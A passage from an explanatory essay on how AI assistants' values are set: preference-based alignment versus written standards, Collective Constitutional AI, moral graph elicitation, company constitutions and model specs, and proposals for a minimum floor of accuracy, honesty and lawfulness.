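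| Informed preferences | Leave it, if he would want that when thinking clearly | A rational, well-informed person can still want to harm himself or others |
| Interest or well-being | Leave it, whatever he wants | Something can be in a person's interest and still be wrong, such as stealing |
| Values | Do what it morally ought to do, "as defined by the individual or society" | People disagree about values, and somebody has to choose which to use |

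*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) repeats the list and asks whether an assistant should consider only its user. The question matters here because the man's landlord and children also have an interest in the rent.

Gabriel prefers values because moral principles can combine the other targets. John Stuart Mill's harm principle, for example, leaves people free to do as they wish unless they harm someone else. An assistant that followed it might let the man gamble with his savings but not with the money that keeps his children housed. Principles can also protect animals and people who aren't born yet, whose interests a user may not care about.

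The words "as defined by the individual or society" seem to make the standard depend on opinion again. Gabriel replies that a machine can only follow people's beliefs about value, not value itself. Those beliefs may track real values, and even if no such values exist, shared ideals help people cooperate. This answer is sensible and practical, but it doesn't make the beliefs correct. Gabriel himself argues that AI can't become ethical just by learning from people's existing choices, because people could be mistaken.

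He does not conclude that engineers should look for the true moral theory and install it. Even someone who had found it couldn't persuade everyone else, so building it into powerful machines would impose her values on people who reasonably disagree. Gabriel wants principles that people with different beliefs can all accept, and considers three ways to find them:

- **Existing agreement.** A Muslim, a Confucian and an atheist may all support human rights for different reasons. Rights against violence have wide support but rule out only some actions. Rights to housing and health care would give a machine more guidance, but fewer people accept them.
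- **Hypothetical agreement.** Rawls imagined people choosing principles without knowing their own beliefs or place in society. Gabriel thinks they would want AI to be safe, would probably want humans to keep some control, and might insist that it benefit the worst off.
- **Voting and adding up.** A machine could combine everyone's moral views, but people's views are often inconsistent, and theorems in voting theory show that every method of combining rankings breaks some mild-looking condition. People could instead discuss and vote on a few general principles.

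All three assume that people are free and equal. A defender of caste rejects this, so he has no reason to regard the resulting principles as neutral. People can also agree on a principle but disagree about its meaning. Gabriel cites a review by Anna Jobin and colleagues of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines, which converged on principles such as justice and privacy but differed substantially on what those principles meant. This favours Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' narrower approach, since people who disagree about justice might quickly agree on how a tax assistant should behave.

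### Principles chosen by the public

In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model replaces human raters and compares pairs of answers using a document of written principles called a constitution. Developers then train the chatbot on those comparisons. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that this is more transparent than RLHF, because the public can read and debate a constitution but can't see why crowdworkers chose one answer over another.

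In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) had members of the public write the principles. They recruited 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and region, and asked them for rules for a chatbot. Participants voted on one another's statements and could add their own after casting 30 votes. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers cut the statements to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense and rules that this kind of training couldn't implement, such as a rule that the AI should report illegal activity.

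To protect minorities, the researchers used a computer to sort participants into groups that voted alike, which produced two groups. They then scored each statement by multiplying the groups' levels of support:

score = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

Suppose group A has 70 per cent of the participants and group B has 30 per cent:

| Statement | Support in A | Support in B | Overall support | Score |
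|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 100% | 70% | 91% | 0.70 |
| Y | 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.74 |

The cut-off was 0.723, so Y would enter the constitution and X would not, even though more people support X. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* points out that the process still involves a kind of majority rule. The scoring gives group B some protection from this, but a religious minority of 20 people would probably be lost within one of the two groups.

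Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's. The first model showed less bias across nine social dimensions and did equally well on tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe the matter positively where the second refused to answer.

The public voted on principles this time, but a vote for a principle, like a rating of an answer, doesn't record the voter's reasons. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, complain that the process found support for statements such as "The AI should always do the right thing". Two people could both vote for that and disagree about every case it covers.

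### How a moral graph works

Klingefjord and colleagues' alternative, moral graph elicitation, starts from what people pay attention to when they make choices that matter to them. Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, they define values as criteria that people use in choosing and that are "not merely instrumental". Someone looking for a restaurant where she can catch up with an old friend needs one that is open, and wants one that suits an intimate conversation. She uses both criteria, but only intimacy is something she cherishes. The method has five steps:

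1. A participant picks one of three questions that a chatbot might receive. A Christian girl is considering an abortion, a parent has a 10-year-old son who won't do his homework, or someone wants to know what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 used.
2. GPT-4 interviews the participant about what a chatbot should consider when it answers. If she offers a slogan, it might ask about a time she lived by it and what she paid attention to then.
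3. GPT-4 turns her answers into a "values card" with a title, a summary and a list of things to attend to. She edits the card until she is satisfied.
4. GPT-4 writes stories in which a person moves from one card's value to another's. The participant reads three and says whether the person in each became wiser.
5. If most participants agree that the person did, the researchers draw an arrow between the two values for that kind of situation.

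Suppose a father first says that children must obey. When asked about his own life, he remembers a strict teacher who saw that he could do better, so his card has the chatbot look for signs of ability that the boy isn't using. A mother's card has it look for what the boy is avoiding when he turns on the computer. Participants might then read about a parent who starts out like the father and learns to ask what is getting in the boy's way.

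One value is "wiser" than another in a given context if a person who has learned to choose by it no longer needs the other one there. The wiser value may clarify what was really important about the other, or balance it against something else. The mother's value would be wiser than the father's if a parent who looked for the obstacle would also notice the ability. This claim is more than a ranking because someone can dispute it with a counterexample, such as a talented boy who is just bored.

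The researchers use PageRank, a method devised for ranking web pages, to find the wisest value for a situation. In a simplified version, each card starts with one point and passes all its points to the card that people judged wiser. If participants judge A wiser than B, and D wiser than A, then B has 1 point, A has 2 and D has 3. Counting only the judgments in each card's favor would tie A and D.

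Klingefjord and colleagues tried the method on 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation. The median participant took 15 minutes. Almost all participants (97 per cent) ended up with a card, and even those who began with "Abortion is murder" usually did. The finished graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small loop. About 89 per cent of participants felt well represented, and a similar share thought their own value had been placed fairly.

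Women who had had or considered an abortion most often produced a card called "Informed Autonomy". The card rose in the PageRank order as more people took part, but fell slightly when the researchers counted direct votes. They take this as a sign that the method can find relevant experience without anyone naming the experts in advance, which is encouraging, though it is only one example.

The stories are the weakest part of the method, because GPT-4 wrote them to make each change look like a gain in wisdom and could perhaps have made the opposite change look just as wise. The researchers could test this by showing half the participants each story in reverse. They acknowledge that the model may bias the results, and that some conflicts are about power and have no wiser value that both sides could accept. For those conflicts, they suggest separate models or a vote. The main evidence for the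 method's legitimacy is a survey of how much participants liked it, so a preferentist could argue that the case for the method still relies on preferences.

### What the companies ask of their assistants

Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a long document on how their assistants should behave. In its constitution for Claude, released in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to look beyond a person's literal request to her underlying goals and unstated standards, and to care about her long-term well-being. Anthropic wants people to return to Claude as they would to a trusted friend, because it does them good and not because they feel compelled. It also asks Claude to respect decisions that are the person's to make. If she wants help with something legal that endangers only herself, Claude should weigh her welfare against her autonomy and generally lean towards autonomy.

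OpenAI first published its Model Spec in 2024 and has revised it several times. The document ranks OpenAI's instructions above those of the business that deploys the model, and the business's above the user's. Within those limits, the model should follow the intention behind a request as well as its wording. In the 2025 versions, if a user's request seems to conflict with their longer-term goals, the model should briefly point this out and then respect the user's decision.

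Under either document, an assistant would probably warn the gambler and then let him spend his own savings. He would have the same right to decide whether he had a mild wish to gamble or a craving, so the assistant would be respecting that right rather than deferring to his preference. The companies have therefore gone some way towards a role-based standard. But they decide its contents themselves, whereas Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone affected to have a say.

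Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, object to the form of constitutions and the Model Spec, which they class as "values-as-text". A passage of text can mix values with slogans and rules without marking which is which, so the model has to infer how they fit together. Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", which would also record why a person values something. A parent, for example, might value honesty because it enables trust, family as part of a flourishing life, and health in order to be there for her children.

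With such a record, an assistant could see why the woman with the chronic illness would hate a cure that tied her to her sister's house. Such a record could also help groups that disagree. One side may want free speech because it helps people find the truth, while the other wants limits on harmful speech to protect people's dignity. If a system records only that the two sides rank the options differently, their dispute looks like a difference in taste. If it also records their reasons, it can look for a rule that serves both.

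Ordinary text can also contain reasons, as Claude's constitution does when Anthropic explains many of its own, so any advantage of a thick model would have to come from its fixed structure. That structure could help a program detect a missing reason or an auditor trace an answer back to a value. Edelman and colleagues concede that these models are still mostly theoretical. They also want the models to separate values from tastes, fads and addictions. This separation is useful for identifying compulsive scrolling, but an assistant would still need a record of the user's tastes for tasks such as ordering ice cream.

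### Whether written standards improve behaviour

There is little direct evidence that written standards make assistants behave better. Huang and colleagues compared two constitutions but didn't compare either with preferences, and they had no direct measure of how closely a model followed its principles. They did find lower bias, but the result doesn't show which principles caused it. *C3AI* (2025) says that earlier research had not investigated how closely a model follows any particular principle in its constitution. It also describes experiments by Kundu and colleagues in which a few general principles about the good of humanity produced fairly harmless assistants, while specific principles gave finer control. Klingefjord and colleagues had not yet run user tests of a model trained on a moral graph.

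None of these studies compared how users fared with a model trained on a standard and one trained on the same people's preferences. If such a test asked users to pick the answers they liked, the model trained on preferences would have an advantage. A fairer test might record how many people had food poisoning after asking about rice, or how many made up with a friend after asking about a quarrel. But the researchers would then need a reason for counting those outcomes, and a preferentist could dispute that reason.

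### If agreement is just another preference

A preferentist can object that people agree to a standard because they prefer it, so preferences still set the standard. Suppose Ana and Ben's village agrees that its charity assistant should pay for urgent needs before monuments. If the agreement makes this rule right, agreeing to the opposite rule would have made that one right instead. But if the rule is right because hunger is more urgent, it would have been right without the agreement.

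Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention two kinds of fair agreement, which lead to different replies. One is a bargain that leaves everyone better off than they were at a fair starting point. This bargain is based on people's preferences, so a preferentist could accept most of it, but he would still have to say what makes a starting point fair. The other comes from Scanlon and requires a standard that nobody could reasonably reject. Ben's dislike of the rule wouldn't be enough reason to reject it under this standard. He would need a reason why neighbours who don't share his faith should buy marble while Ana goes hungry.

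Zhi-Xuan and colleagues lean towards Scanlon's kind. It answers the objection, since the standard now depends on reasons. But the villagers then need a view about which complaints are reasonable, and Scanlon feared that arguments for giving priority to urgent needs might be circular. The villagers' agreement would still be valuable, since people cooperate more readily with rules they have accepted. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also expect people to agree on rules more easily than on a scale for ranking every outcome. This is plausible, because Rosa and Clare could both insist on an honest assistant even if they never agreed about champagne.

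### Who takes part

Someone has to decide whose agreement counts. Huang and colleagues invited only Americans, and they excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI because earlier trials with them had gone badly. Klingefjord and colleagues say it remains to be seen whether their method would work in Nigeria, China or the United Arab Emirates. The guidelines in Jobin's review came disproportionately from companies and rich countries. A vote on who may take part wouldn't solve the problem, because someone would first have to decide who could vote.

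Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would sometimes give extra power to those with most at stake. For example, copyright holders might get a veto over a chatbot that could produce their stories, even if most users would enjoy it. The suggestion is attractive, but many people can say that a chatbot affects them. A restaurant owner might want to veto honest answers about his kitchen. Somebody has to decide, before the negotiation starts, that the copyright holders' claim justifies a veto and the restaurant owner's doesn't.

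They reply that people don't always need a single agreement. If two flatmates want assistants with different manners, each can have her own, because neither assistant much affects the other flatmate. Where a system could seriously harm others, designers can ask what those people would agree to if they took part. This gives some protection to babies, future generations and a friend who is absent when a chatbot gives advice about a quarrel. But the designers must work out what the absent people would accept, and they may judge in their own favour.

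Adding up preferences doesn't avoid the problem of who decides, since someone must still choose whose preferences to count and how to weight them. That problem is therefore not a fair reason to reject written standards in favor of preferences. But even if all the right people helped write a standard, it might not be a good one. Jayamma, for example, might take part and agree that an assistant for kiln workers need never mention what the men earn.

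### A floor beneath any agreement

Like Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, Kazeev and Phan (2026) reject preferences as the standard in *Position*, but they warn that people with unjust values may negotiate an unjust agreement. They cite estimates that about 80 per cent of children aged 2 to 14 experience violent discipline in a given month, and that about 30 per cent of adults think physical punishment is necessary to raise a child properly. In Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt, roughly nine in ten survey respondents said people commonly get jobs through personal connections, so an assistant that adapted to local custom might help a manager hire his cousin.

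One proposal is to set minimum standards that no negotiation can lower. Under this proposal, an assistant should aim at competence, which means solving the user's actual problem, while staying factually accurate, honest and lawful. It can't break these constraints even when doing so would solve the problem. It may write a persuasive sales pitch but may not invent a customer's testimonial. It also may not exaggerate a treatment's chance of success to keep a patient taking her pills, even if the lie would make her healthier. Within these constraints, it can adapt to people who put family before career or conservation before growth.

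Kazeev and Phan expect critics to call this floor a Western invention. They admit that it comes from a tradition, but argue that each part can be tested without relying on public opinion. We can check a claim's accuracy against the facts, and a model's honesty against its own probabilities. This is a good answer for factual accuracy, since voting can't change whether a vaccine is safe. But such a test only shows whether an assistant meets a standard, not why it should give that standard priority over others that could also be measured, such as obedience to parents.

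A fixed floor may also contain mistakes, so Kazeev and Phan want developers to publish each version with reasons and let affected communities challenge it. A simulation in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) supports the general worry about standards that don't change. It modelled personal assistants that pulled people back towards an outdated picture of their values. When conditions changed, strong alignment of this kind could leave people stuck with values that no longer suited them. The simulation is only loosely relevant because it assumed that assistants have this pull and modelled users' past values, not written rules.

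The floor also seems too low to keep an AI from endorsing domestic violence, although Kazeev and Phan say it would. Suppose a father lives in one of the more than 130 jurisdictions where parents may legally hit their children, and he asks how to punish his son for lying. An accurate assistant would have to tell him that hitting children harms their development. If he says he knows this and only wants the boy to obey, helping him hit the boy would involve no false statement and no crime. It might even count as competent, because Kazeev and Phan define success by the user's goal.

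They do say that safety limits on lawful but harmful answers would remain, and such a limit could protect the boy. But that limit doesn't follow from accuracy, honesty, lawfulness or competence. Scanlon's test does better, since a child could reasonably reject a rule that let an assistant help his father hurt him. Rejecting it is reasonable because of what the beating does to him, even if he has grown up thinking he deserves it and would never object.
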